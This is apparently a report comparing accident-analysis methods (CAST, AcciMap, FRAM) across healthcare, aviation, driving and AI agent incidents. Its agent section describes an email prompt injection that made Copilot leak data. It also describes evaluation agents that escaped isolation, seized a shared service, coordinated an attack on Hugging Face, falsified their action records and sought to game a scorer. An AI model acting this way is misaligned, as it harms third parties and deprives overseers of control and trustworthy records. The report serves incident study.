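| Engineers | Chose claims as a stand-in for need | Knew little about the medical and social context; had no better measure; got no feedback from actual use |
| Administrators | Approved the algorithm | Could not see how it worked; got no feedback on how well it worked |
| Algorithm | Did not enrol patients with complex needs | Predicted future claims, not future needs |
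| Doctors | Did not enrol patients with complex needs | Some assignments were automatic; doctors trusted the algorithm and had a similar bias |

One of the engineers' reasons is doubtful. Walsh and Schulker say that no better measure of need was available, yet they recommend one, the number of active chronic conditions a patient has. Perhaps the engineers had only claims data and could not count conditions reliably, or perhaps nobody asked them to try. These explanations call for different remedies. Interviews with the engineers could have settled which was true, but Walsh and Schulker report none.

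Looking at the structure as a whole, they find that the algorithm had a great deal of authority, that nobody received feedback on its decisions, and that doctors and administrators had knowledge that could have improved the design. They suggest filling the feedback gap by tracking the number of active chronic conditions among enrolled patients. An average for all enrolled patients would not reveal the bias, so a hospital would have to compare Black and white patients with the same score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. If the Black patients have more conditions, the algorithm is underestimating their needs.

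Walsh and Schulker make four recommendations:

1. Include medical experts and people from varied backgrounds in designing and reviewing the algorithm.
2. Train the model to predict something other than claims, such as the number of active chronic conditions.
3. Collect and publish the algorithm's decisions, without patients' identities, so that doctors, administrators and patients can see trends for each group.
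4. Try other ways of dividing the work between the model and people, such as having it advise doctors or audit their decisions.

Of the four recommendations, changing what the model predicts has the best evidence. According to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*, Obermeyer and colleagues reduced the bias by 84% when they stopped relying on a single kind of prediction, such as future cost. The other three have no comparable figure. Expert review and published results both seem sensible, but they depend on someone noticing the disparity and having the power to act on it.

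Giving doctors more of the decision might achieve less than it appears to. Walsh and Schulker themselves warn that it helps only if the doctors do not have the same bias as the model. Another problem is that the process sent only 42% of patients to a doctor. About 3% got a place automatically, and the bottom 55% got neither. If the algorithm put a sick patient in that bottom group, the process never brought that patient to a doctor's attention. Letting doctors overrule the algorithm would not help such patients unless doctors also reviewed some low scores.

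This analysis explains more about a learned component than the CAST analysis of the forklift did. The inquiry into the forklift's detector risked ending at "the model scored it low". Here, the engineers' choice of what the model should predict explains the low scores well, and investigators can ask them why they made it. But Obermeyer and colleagues had already found that explanation with statistics. CAST showed who had lacked feedback and which other controls might have caught the problem. Nobody has yet shown that it would help as much with a model whose behaviour is still unexplained.

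### Causes outside the healthcare system

Walsh and Schulker drew the boundary of their analysis at the healthcare system, so the engineers and administrators are the highest controllers in their diagram. But their account of the causes starts outside that boundary, with groups of people who use essential medical services less than they need to. No controller in the diagram is responsible for access to care, and none of the four recommendations would improve it.

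An AcciMap would have made these outside causes harder to leave out. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* lists ten steps from the latest AcciMap guidelines, in which the analyst constructs an Actor Map before identifying any contributing factors. An analyst of this case would therefore have had to consider insurers, regulators and suppliers before knowing whether they had contributed. The upper levels might have raised questions like these:

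| Level | Questions for investigators |
|---|---|
| Government | How did public policy affect who could get care? Did any law require a test for racial disparities? |
| Regulators and associations | Did anyone outside the hospitals review such algorithms? Did professional bodies advise against using cost as a measure of need? |
| Company management | Why did the supplier choose to predict cost? What had its customers asked for? |

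The questions about the supplier look the most promising. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the algorithm as a commercial product that affected millions of patients and was typical of an industry-wide approach. If several suppliers made the same choice, one team's ignorance of medicine is a weak explanation for it.

Money may be a better explanation. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* notes that these programmes can reduce costs as well as improve patients' health. A hospital that wanted to save money might have thought a prediction of cost was exactly right. This explanation belongs in the engineers' row, but it is easier to find when the analysis includes the engineers' customers. The remedy would then include deciding whether the programme is meant to save money or to treat the sickest patients, because no choice of training data can settle that.

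CAST allows a wider boundary than this. Leveson's control structures normally extend up to legislatures, so Walsh and Schulker could have included the same organisations. Their absence is easier to miss in a control structure, which looks complete even when it stops at the hospital administrators, than in an AcciMap, where the top rows would have been visibly empty.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAXs, Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases the crew could not overcome the effects of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser on the tail. According to the NASA paper *Analyses of the Boeing 737-MAX Accidents*, Boeing designed MCAS to make the aircraft handle like an earlier 737. MCAS relied on a single sensor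 to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

MCAS followed written rules, which makes it a good comparison for the healthcare algorithm. Rose (2024), in *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards*, used CAST to find out why the safety assessment had not revealed the danger. Rose observes that most inquiries had identified faulty assumptions about the pilots without systematically questioning the methods of assessment that let those assumptions through. (The NTSB had gone some way towards this in September 2019, with a report on the assumptions used in safety assessment and seven recommendations to the US aviation regulator.)

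Rose's clearest example is the unwritten assumption that a false MCAS activation would always move the stabiliser continuously. It underlay the documented assumption that if the stabiliser kept moving the nose down without a command, the crew would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for it. The unwritten assumption was wrong, because each MCAS command could move the stabiliser by no more than 2.5°, pilots could counter the movement with their electric trim switches, and MCAS then waited five seconds after it reset. The pilots' procedure was for movement that "occurs continuously", so the symptoms did not clearly match it.

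The standards did little to expose this assumption, because engineers tend to list only the assumptions they doubt. Engineers following the standards must also assume that crews will follow documented procedures. They use such assumptions to rate how severe a failure would be, then base design decisions on that rating, so a mistaken belief about pilots could make a single sensor look acceptable.

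Rose found two further weaknesses. Fault trees work with probabilities, but it is hard to put a meaningful probability on an unsafe interaction between functions that are all working as intended. The standards give little guidance on loops, such as pilots and software repeatedly undoing each other's actions. Under the standards, engineers should combine a failure with another event only if the two are independent, and Rose questions whether an aircraft's departure from normal flight is independent of an uncommanded MCAS activation.

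Rose's thesis then applies STPA to the same systems and concludes that this kind of hazard analysis helps with all four weaknesses. Leveson, who created both CAST and STPA, supervised the thesis, so the same conclusion would be more persuasive from an unconnected team.

The MCAS and healthcare cases have a lot in common. In both, the software did what its developers had specified, and the specification rested on a mistaken assumption. The cases differ more in how an analyst could check the assumption:

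| | MCAS | Healthcare algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| What the developers specified | Rules for when and how far to move the stabiliser | Something to predict, and past claims to learn from |
| Mistaken assumption | A false activation would be continuous | Cost is a fair measure of need |
| How to check it | Compare the rules with the pilots' procedure | Compare the health of many patients with the same score |
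| How to correct it | Change the rules | Change what the model predicts, retrain it and measure again |

An engineer who had the MCAS rules and the pilots' procedure could have found the mismatch by comparing them, before the aircraft carried any passengers. Documents about the healthcare algorithm would not have been enough, because the assumption failed for a reason outside the software. Even with an accurate description such as "predicts future cost", the analyst also had to know how cost relates to illness in different groups, which a single patient's score could not show.

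Correcting a learned component is also less certain than changing a written rule. Even an 84% reduction leaves some of the bias in place. An analyst who investigated the remaining bias might find that the new measure of need was flawed too, or might have to examine how the model uses its inputs, which CAST provides little help with. Changing a written rule can also have side effects, but the engineer can at least read the new rule before anyone flies with it.

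### AcciMap and FRAM reports

Apart from the Tempe analyses, published AcciMap and FRAM studies of past failures involving a learned component are hard to find. Most users of these methods work in older industries. *An analysis of systemic incident investigation methodologies*, a review of methods used for serious injuries and deaths, includes a 2018 study in which Woolley, Goode, Read and Salmon applied AcciMap to 100 reports from Australian construction companies. *TRAM* adapts AcciMap to telecommunications incidents. Nothing in this work rules out applying AcciMap to learned components, but it doesn't test how well AcciMap represents them.

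Robodebt, an Australian government scheme for recovering welfare payments, would be an obvious subject for an AcciMap. Its algorithm compared welfare recipients' records with tax office income data, a comparison that requires no trained model. The University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes* (2022) presents an analysis by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, who attribute the failure to limits on what organisations and their staff can do. Technical design limits what a system can cope with, management policies limit what workers may do, and cultural and political conditions can limit how rationally managers decide. *Robodebt* (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2024) also treats the scheme as a sociotechnical failure.

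The technical, managerial and political limits correspond roughly to AcciMap's lower, middle and upper levels, so much of the material for a map already exists. An analyst would still have to link the causes, and "political conditions limited managers" is too general to do that. An AcciMap would need arrows from particular government decisions to particular choices about the algorithm, with evidence for each.

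FRAM has a similar gap. The fuzzy-logic study of the Cali crash covers cockpit automation, but the flight computer followed written rules and a database. Carlucci and colleagues modelled an AI coding agent before any accident had happened. In medicine, researchers often use FRAM to compare guidelines with practice, as *Evaluation of cardiovascular fall risk assessment and managment in Dutch fall clinics* does for patients at risk of falling.

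The same comparison would suit the healthcare algorithm, which sent doctors about 14 patients for every one it enrolled automatically. Walsh and Schulker say doctors trusted the algorithm and had a similar bias, but a FRAM analyst would also ask how doctors got through so many referrals on an ordinary day. If they had only a minute for each, they might have relied on the score because it was quick. In that case, a better algorithm would still help, but training doctors to question the score probably would not.

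Some studies of automated driving use older methods. *One of the First Fatalities of a Self-Driving Car* (Ergin, 2022) analyses a 2016 crash in Florida in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck's trailer. Ergin investigated human error with the Five Whys technique, in which the analyst repeatedly asks "why?", and equipment failure with Barrier Analysis, which examines the safeguards that should have prevented the harm. The driver had about 7.25 seconds to react, or roughly 240 metres at 119 km/h, but neither braked nor steered. Ergin concluded that human error was the central cause, but also discussed over-reliance on the automation and the limits of the car's emergency systems.

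The choice of tools encourages this conclusion, because separate inquiries into human error and equipment failure make it harder to see how one led to the other. A CAST analyst would put the driver and the car in one control structure and ask what information the car gave the driver about its limits, and what feedback it received about his attention. The official crash report attributed the failure of the assistance systems partly to the truck crossing the car's path. A CAST analyst would also ask why the car could not respond to a crossing truck. The cause might be a sensor, a written rule or the examples used to train the car's image recognition.

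### Choosing the case and the boundary

A single case report can show that a method is usable on a certain kind of failure and suggest causes to look for elsewhere, but it cannot show how common those causes are. Walsh and Schulker claim that certain unsafe control actions recur across AI systems. They may well be right, but their detailed analysis covers only one system.

The healthcare algorithm is also an unusually easy case, because the analysts could look up why the model behaved as it did. A harder test would apply CAST to a few entries picked at random and report how often the analysts could explain the model's behaviour. They might usually fail, but the failures would be informative if the analysts recorded which facts they lacked.

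The boundary of an analysis affects its findings just as strongly. Rose set out to learn why safety assessment had missed the danger, and all four of the main findings concern assessment standards. Walsh and Schulker ended their analysis at the healthcare system, and all four of their recommendations are for people who build or use the algorithm. These choices don't make the findings wrong, but a reader who sees only the finished diagram may mistake a decision about scope for a discovery about causes. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* examines how the metaphors and diagrams in accident models can guide or bias an analysis.

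Readers can check whether the recommendations depend on the boundary by extending it to include one more organisation. In the healthcare case they do, because adding the supplier's customers raises the question of what the programme was for. Authors could make this check easier by listing the organisations they left out and explaining why.

The boundary needs particular scrutiny when the company involved in an accident commissions the investigation. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her during a second manoeuvre. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) draws on an external investigation that Cruise paid for, which produced a 109-page report and a separate, redacted 86-page technical analysis. The report blames poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude for how the company dealt with regulators afterwards.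 The car had begun the second manoeuvre almost instantly, before remote staff could assess the situation. To find out whether the same leadership had influenced that design, a reader would have to connect the two documents, and the redactions make this harder.

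## Incidents with AI agents and the records they leave

An investigator of the forklift accident would have a score and an image from the detector, and little else to explain what the detector did. AI agents leave much fuller records. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, and many run on language models. Before acting, these models often generate text, called a chain of thought, that works through the task and what to do next. Investigators can read this text afterwards, and it often looks like an answer to CAST's central question of why an action made sense at the time.

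How much it helps depends on the method, because each one needs different facts:

| Method | What the analyst needs | What an agent's records supply | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | Each controller's responsibilities, commands, feedback and reasons | The agent's inputs, actions and chain of thought | The reasons of engineers and managers |
| AcciMap | Decisions and conditions on every level, with evidence for the links | Events on the lowest levels | Decisions by companies, regulators and government |
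| FRAM | What each activity needs, and how its output varies on ordinary days | Logs of ordinary runs, if anyone kept them | The daily routine of the people involved |

### The agent incident framework

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes three classes of cause, including system factors and contextual factors. System factors are choices made in building the agent, such as its training data, the learning method, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the code that connects the model to its tools (the scaffolding). Contextual factors are circumstances of the particular task, such as an ambiguous request, a tool that stops responding, or a web page with hidden malicious instructions.

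Cognitive errors are flaws in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The paper illustrates them with a coding assistant that adds payments to a website. The assistant might overlook existing code, miss that subscriptions need repeated billing, build its own card form when a safer one is available, or leave out error handling.

The framework borrows from human-factors methods, including HFACS, an aviation method that sorts causes into organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and unsafe acts. The two lower levels correspond fairly clearly to the framework's contextual factors and cognitive errors, but the two upper levels have no clear counterparts. A badly chosen training method counts as a system factor, but there is no class for the manager who approved it or the deadline that manager was working to. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which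 recommends that insurers demand reports covering all three classes, notes that aviation investigators almost always study the organisational decisions behind a technical failure. An AcciMap analyst would also need information about those decisions.

FRAM would suit one of the framework's examples, an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model that made it flatter its users. OpenAI suspected that several changes to the model's training, which had each looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem together, much as the lamps and the threshold did in the warehouse.

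To find out which causes apply, investigators need three kinds of information:

- activity logs, which record everything that went into and came out of the model and its scaffolding
- system documentation and access, including a log of changes to each version and, in serious cases, the chance to run the same model again
- tool information, such as what each tool allowed the agent to do and what errors it returned

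The paper recommends that companies put the less sensitive items in the incident report and keep the rest for investigators who ask. What investigators can obtain then depends on how long companies keep their records. Anthropic's default retention period in 2025 was 30 days, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage at all. A company that discovers an incident within 30 days can still save the relevant logs, but it will probably let the logs of ordinary runs expire, and a FRAM analyst needs those for comparison.

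EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows what analysts cannot determine without such records. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot disclose confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the problem after they reported it. It is unclear from the public advisories whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from a user's request, or recognised the difference and complied anyway. A CAST analyst would call the first a flawed process model. The second points to how the developers trained the model to rank instructions from different sources, and needs a different fix.

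Public incident databases provide even less information, because they rely mostly on news articles. The framework paper reports finding none of its three kinds of information in the AI Incident Database or the OECD's monitor. The same gap limited Walsh and Schulker's review of 100 entries. Even the harm can be hard to judge. In a pilot study for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers rated the harm in ten incidents from the AI Incident Database and reached only "fair" agreement. MIT suggests this was partly because the reports were incomplete.

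*AUDITA* (2026) proposes certified records for multi-agent systems. These records would serve both CAST, which avoids assigning blame, and the insurers and courts that have to apportion it. The two uses may conflict, because engineers who expect a court to read their records have a reason to write less in them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended each agent to work in isolation. But about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service. They reached the internet, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, compromising parts of its production systems between 11 and 13 July.

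According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had been leaving one another messages on the same service since May, and an internal team noticed this around the end of that month. On 27 June, an alert led responders to similar activity during an ExploitGym run, but they advised that OpenAI did not need to stop it. In early July the agents overloaded the service, and OpenAI found that they had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the weakness it knew about and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, but the agents had a new message board by the next day. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

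Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's report. The two cover rather different ground:

| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
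|---|---|---|
| Agents' actions | Timeline from April to July, including attacks on OpenAI's own systems | Mainly 7 to 13 July, from about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries |
| Recorded reasoning | Summarised | Quoted, paraphrased and sorted by motive |
| Evaluation set-up | Purpose, safeguards and difficulty of the tasks | Instructions to agents, impossible tasks, agents' running time |
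| Training | Behaviours that training had rewarded | Out of scope |
| Company decisions | Listed, with few reasons | Safeguards, response and repairs out of scope |

This record is unusually full for an AI incident, but it has weaknesses that a flight recorder does not. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. Most transcripts were missing small pieces, and in about 7% an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. All the cases of falsification the investigators found were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. According to OpenAI's report, no attempt the company observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two reports may be describing different logs, but neither makes this clear.

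Nobody could read so much text in six days, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and that they could not exclude deliberate deception. They also could not rerun the other model, an internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents in the attack. This rules out the most useful test in the agent framework, repeating the incident with one thing changed.

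### Filling in the three diagrams

Several organisations have analysed the incident with other schemes. *MAESTRO Analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic Agent Hacking Incidents* (Huang, 2026) uses a seven-layer model, and IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places the incident on a severity scale. A brief search found no published CAST analysis of any agent incident from 2025 or 2026. The search did not cover AcciMap or FRAM. The mapping below is this report's own.

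A CAST analyst could fill in much of the control structure from the two reports:

| Controller | Unsafe control action | What the reports supply | What remains blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training engineers | Ran training that rewarded cheating and probing of the surroundings | OpenAI found the pattern in later reviews | What the engineers could see at the time |
| On-call responders | Advised on 27 June against stopping the evaluation | They knew agents were using a service as a message board | Why that seemed acceptable |
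| Whoever approved the restart | Let evaluations resume on 7 July | OpenAI had repaired the known weakness | Who decided, and what they had heard about the messages |
| Agents | Attacked Hugging Face | Actions and chains of thought | How well the text reflects what produced the actions |

The clearest finding concerns feedback. An internal team had seen the message board in May and the responders had seen it in June, yet OpenAI writes that in early July the message board's existence and significance were "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring chains of thought, but had used it mainly on internal coding work. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

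In the forklift case, only the manager could give reasons. The last column shows the opposite problem, with pages of the agents' apparent reasons and almost none of the people's. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Leveson would want to know what the responders thought they were seeing on 27 June. Perhaps agents misused internal services so often that one more case seemed routine. Interviews could establish this with fairly little effort, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing its processes. A hazard analysis made in advance would also have saved time, since *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that a CAST investigation can reuse the control structure from such an analysis.

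An AcciMap would have full lower levels and nearly empty upper ones. Neither report covers what any regulator required of OpenAI. At the company level, OpenAI names two safety bodies that oversaw its repairs, so an analyst would ask whether either had considered the evaluation beforehand. Hugging Face and the supplier of the shared service would each need a separate set of levels. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its side, which would help fill in Hugging Face's levels.

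Unusually, an experiment supports one arrow in the map, from "evaluation ran without product safeguards" to the attack. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the system prompt and software from its products. The arrow doesn't quite pass HPOG's test, because the attack might have happened even with those safeguards. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and one agent's discovery was enough to draw in hundreds of others.

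FRAM fits OpenAI's explanation best. OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs and messages from other agents. Two of these are things OpenAI wanted, since it values persistence and trains its models to cooperate through an official tool. The record gives some idea of how the three combined. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could work for longer were also more likely to join the board. Once one agent had confirmed a way into Hugging Face's data, participation among the agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90%, which is amplification in Hollnagel's sense.

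A FRAM analyst would lack transcripts of ordinary runs, because the ones Wijk and colleagues studied came from searches for agents that had used the message board or shown signs of the intrusion. Tens of thousands of other agents ran at the same time, and some of them must have faced an impossible task and failed it. Comparing those agents with the ones that joined would show what normally absorbs the variation. OpenAI presumably has the data, because it published participation rates for different amounts of reasoning.

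### Representing many agents

None of the methods has a standard way to draw 1,200 agents. A CAST analyst could put them all in one box, since OpenAI controlled them in the same way, but that would omit the control they had over one another. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 agents in a random sample had received work that traced back to it. The agents also developed conventions for claiming a task, placing a hold on it and vetoing a proposal. When one agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped the idea. In another case, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, received none and went ahead.

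CAST has suitable terms for this. The veto was a control action that enforced a constraint, and the 40-second wait left no time for feedback. The analyst would draw a second control structure that nobody had designed and that competed with OpenAI's for control of the same agents. The analyst would need to draw several versions of it, because it changed within hours. The main coordinators of the attack all stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why.

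An AcciMap would place nearly all of this on one level, with arrows between agents running sideways. Most analysts would probably settle for a single box reading "agents share methods on message board". That box is accurate and useful to a manager, but it doesn't show whether the agents were a crowd copying a discovery or a group with coordinators. The two cases need different remedies, since stopping a few agents would do little against a crowd.

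FRAM avoids the problem of modelling large numbers of agents because its units are activities. "To look for a way past the scorer" is one function whether one agent performs it or a thousand do. The analyst can add "to assign work" as another function and connect the two in a loop. However, the model doesn't show which agents did what unless the analyst records it separately, and this matters when the 5% of agents running on a released model may have behaved differently from the rest.

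### Recorded reasoning that reads like a motive

Some of the chains of thought would count as confessions if a person had written them. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued on the grounds that the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. An analyst has to decide where to place such text on the diagram.

In CAST, the agents' mistaken belief about the scoring belongs in their process model. They had found a way to produce the answers to their tasks without solving them, but their text shows that they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting what they had. Much of the attack was a search for information about a check that did not exist. Correcting the process model would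 be a poor remedy, because agents that knew how the scoring worked would just have cheated more easily.

The process model explains why the cheating took this form, but the analyst still has to explain why the agent cheated. Ashby's conditions require every controller to have a goal, and a thermostat's temperature setting is enough to meet that requirement. An analyst can therefore give the agent the goal "obtain a passing score" to describe what its actions tended towards, without claiming that it wanted anything. This description can be tested against the agent's behaviour. The agent that had sent hundreds of assignments treated Hugging Face's systems as a possible route to its own test environment, and seemed to stop pursuing them when other agents found no connection. A change in behaviour when a route to a passing score closes is better evidence of such a goal than any sentence in a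 transcript.

CAST can also analyse deception through its effect on the person deceived. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) considers an agent that behaves well only when it can predict that someone will check its output. The human controller then thinks the agent works better than it does, which the paper classifies as a flawed process model. This directs attention to feedback that the agent can't predict or alter.

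Labelling an AcciMap box "Agent decides to join attack" treats the agent as an actor and may lead readers to blame the software. "Agent joins attack after reading message board" records the same event without a motive. The second wording is safer, provided the analyst adds the chain of thought as evidence that reading the board led the agent to join.

Of the three methods, FRAM requires the analyst to make the fewest assumptions. It treats the agent's choice of next step as an output that varied with the difficulty of the task and the messages the agent received. This description also leaves out more than the other two methods do. At least a fifth of the agents in the transcripts showed clear interest in tampering with their own records, usually to fool the scorer and rarely, as far as anyone found, to fool people. Calling those records "imprecise" would be true but badly misleading. Carlucci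 and colleagues foresaw this difficulty for agents that evade monitoring.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sensibly defines cognitive errors as observable flaws in behaviour, without assuming a human-like mental state, and warns that a chain of thought does not always match the process that produced the action. People who read the Hugging Face records attributed different motives to the agents. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was finding out what it could do. According to OpenAI's report, the agents were looking for solutions to steal. Wijk and colleagues think the main aim was to understand the scorer. They had an AI model analyse 100 agents that joined at the peak, and had little time to check its results. In that analysis, the primary motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or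 other agents' transcripts for about 30%.

Knowing which of these motives was at work matters less for preventing another incident than knowing where they came from. OpenAI reports that training had rewarded agents for copying hidden answers and for getting around obstacles in their surroundings, and that both behaviours became more common as training went on. In CAST terms, this is the slow training loop, and an analysis should no more stop at "the agent wanted to pass" than at "the model scored it low". The Decoder reports that METR has argued that a full investigation should try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned repairs would address its causes, which could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues had six days, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded both questions.

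## Studies made before any accident: driving simulators and hazard analyses

An investigation begins with an accident, so its records mostly cover work that went wrong. Researchers who study a system before any accident can watch the work go well, as Grabbe and colleagues did with FRAM and a driving simulator. Researchers can also list the ways the work could go wrong, and for AI systems they often do this with STPA, which uses the same control structure as CAST.

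### A FRAM model of overtaking

Grabbe and colleagues argue that drivers prevent crashes as well as cause them. They were responding to advocates of automated driving, who often say that human error causes about 90% of crashes and conclude that replacing drivers would prevent about as many. The study compared people and automation in one manoeuvre, overtaking on a rural road, to find out what each contributes. Rural roads accounted for 58% of Germany's fatal accidents in 2018, and overtaking is the most common cause of collisions with oncoming vehicles there.

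In the scenario, a car carrying someone in a hurry is stuck behind another doing 80 km/h on a straight, dry road with a limit of 100 km/h. A third car follows, and traffic approaches in the other lane at 100 km/h. If the overtaking car needs to gain 50 metres on the slower one, this takes 9 seconds at the speed limit, during which it and the oncoming traffic close on each other by 500 metres. A person drives the overtaking car in one version, and a "Level 4" automated system drives it in the other. Level 4 means the system needs no human backup in the conditions it was built for. People drive the other cars in both versions.

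The researchers first modelled overtaking as imagined, using a published task analysis of driving based on the UK Highway Code, driving manuals and observation on the road. They turned its logical conditions ("if", "while") into links between functions. To study overtaking as done, they had ten experienced drivers drive the scene in a simulator, three times in each of the four cars. The drivers thought aloud on the second run, and on the third the researchers stopped the simulation five times to ask what they would do next. Seven human-factors experts helped correct the combined model, which ended up with 285 functions and 799 links, compared with six functions in the forklift model.

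The researchers then estimated how much the performance of each function varied. Thirty drivers wearing eye trackers repeated the scene in the simulator. This captured actions such as steering, but not most of what drivers noticed or decided. For those functions, the researchers asked another 30 people what percentage of the time they did each task too early, on time, too late or not at all, and how precisely they did it. The researchers had no comparable data for automation, so they asked twelve experts, most of them from the German car industry, how an automated car would most probably perform each task. Six experts rated each function.

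The scoring is simple at first. An output scores 1 if it is on time, 2 if too early, 4 if too late and 5 if it never comes. It also scores 1 if it is precise, 3 if acceptable and 5 if imprecise. Suppose people do a task on time in 90% of cases and too late in 10%, and do it precisely in 20% and acceptably in 80%. Then:

- timing = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3
- precision = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6
- variability = 1.3 × 2.6 = 3.38, on a scale from 1 to 25

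For each link, the researchers multiplied this score by factors for whether the variation would grow or shrink as it passed to the next function. They then weighted the result by how strongly both functions are connected to the rest of the model. The functions with the highest totals are the "risk functions", and those that are both variable and well connected are "critical".

| Result | Human driver | Automation |
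|---|---|---|
| Risk functions | 23 | 22 |
| Most common kinds of risk function | Actions and whole manoeuvres | Perception and judgement |
| Functions with high variability | 5 | 25 |
| Share of functions that are critical | 19% | 26% |

The similar numbers of risk functions mean little because they depend on the cut-off the researchers chose, and a stricter one would have left five for the human driver. It is more informative to compare which functions were critical. For human drivers, the most critical were keeping their distance and following the car in front, which automation did steadily. For automation, observing oncoming traffic stood out. Its output feeds eleven other functions, five of which the car performs while watching the traffic. Most of these five are highly variable, and all five feed the decision whether to overtake.

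### How drivers prevent collisions

Accident records include overtaking manoeuvres that ended in a crash, but not those that a driver decided against or those where another driver prevented a crash. Grabbe and colleagues note that nobody knows how many accidents drivers prevent, because researchers have collected data mainly on accidents.

The FRAM model suggests how drivers avoid some crashes. Judging whether it is safe to overtake depends on many other functions, so it is exposed to a lot of variation. In the human version of the model, the judgement passes on very little of this variation, because a driver who is unsure of the gap can wait. In the automated version, the judgement is highly variable, so a poor estimate is more likely to become a poor decision. Automation could therefore prevent many crashes caused by following too closely and still cause some that drivers now avoid.

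The other drivers also help. Grabbe and colleagues list functions for them that include preparing to leave a larger opening for the overtaking car and, for the oncoming driver, preparing to brake. When a person drives the overtaking car and leaves an uneven gap to the car in front, nine of the twelve links from that function lead to the driver behind, who can allow for it. An AcciMap of a head-on collision would have no box for such help unless somebody had failed to give it. Similarly, workers may have stepped out of the forklift's way many times under the new lamps, and the site would have had no record of it.

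The evidence for this is weaker than one might expect from the number of functions. The researchers did not link several simulators together, so they never saw one driver rescue another. They compared what a function receives with what it passes on, and inferred from this that people absorb variation. For a mental function such as judging a gap, the figure for what it passes on probably rests on drivers' own reports. Drivers may well overrate their own judgement, and Grabbe and colleagues accept that people have limited awareness of how they perform.

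German accident data give a reason for caution about the model. Its risk functions for the human driver include the most common cause of fatal overtaking accidents on rural roads, overtaking despite oncoming traffic (42%), and the third most common, errors in rejoining the lane (14%). They do not cover the second most common, overtaking when the traffic situation is unclear (19%), because people's observation of traffic and road conditions is rated as low-risk. None of these functions concerns perception. Self-assessment could explain this, since drivers who overlook something often don't know that they did. The model also has no separate function for paying attention, so the conduct that the NTSB named as the probable cause in Tempe would be hard to find in it.

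The figures for automation have a different weakness. Drivers estimated how often they did a task late, but each expert chose only the automation's most likely result. If three experts chose "on time" and three chose "too late", the automation is late half the time in the model. Some of its apparent variability may therefore be disagreement among the six experts. Grabbe cites some independent support for the general pattern, an analysis of road tests in California between 2014 and 2017 in which 64% of handovers to the safety driver were attributed to problems with the machine-learning system's decisions. But both the tests and the ratings are too old to be used to judge a car on the road in 2026. The ratings describe the automation of 2021 and what the experts expected soon after.

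The researchers also set the weights for connectedness by their own judgement. They gave the number of links four times the weight of feedback loops, although loops are an obvious place to look for resonance. They used the same functions for the human and the automated driver, which makes the two comparable but leaves out functions that only software has, such as resetting an object's tracking history in Uber's car. The kinds of function in the model range from driving tasks to road signs and vehicle equipment, but they do not include training.

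Based on these results, Grabbe and colleagues advise against automating the whole manoeuvre. They recommend that the driver decide whether to overtake and do most of the passing, while automation does most of the pulling out and merging back. They concede that dividing a task so finely could confuse drivers and cause information to be lost between driver and car. Their recommendation is less useful in practice than the question the study adds to an investigation, which is what people used to do at this point that the machine does not.

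### STPA applied to AI systems
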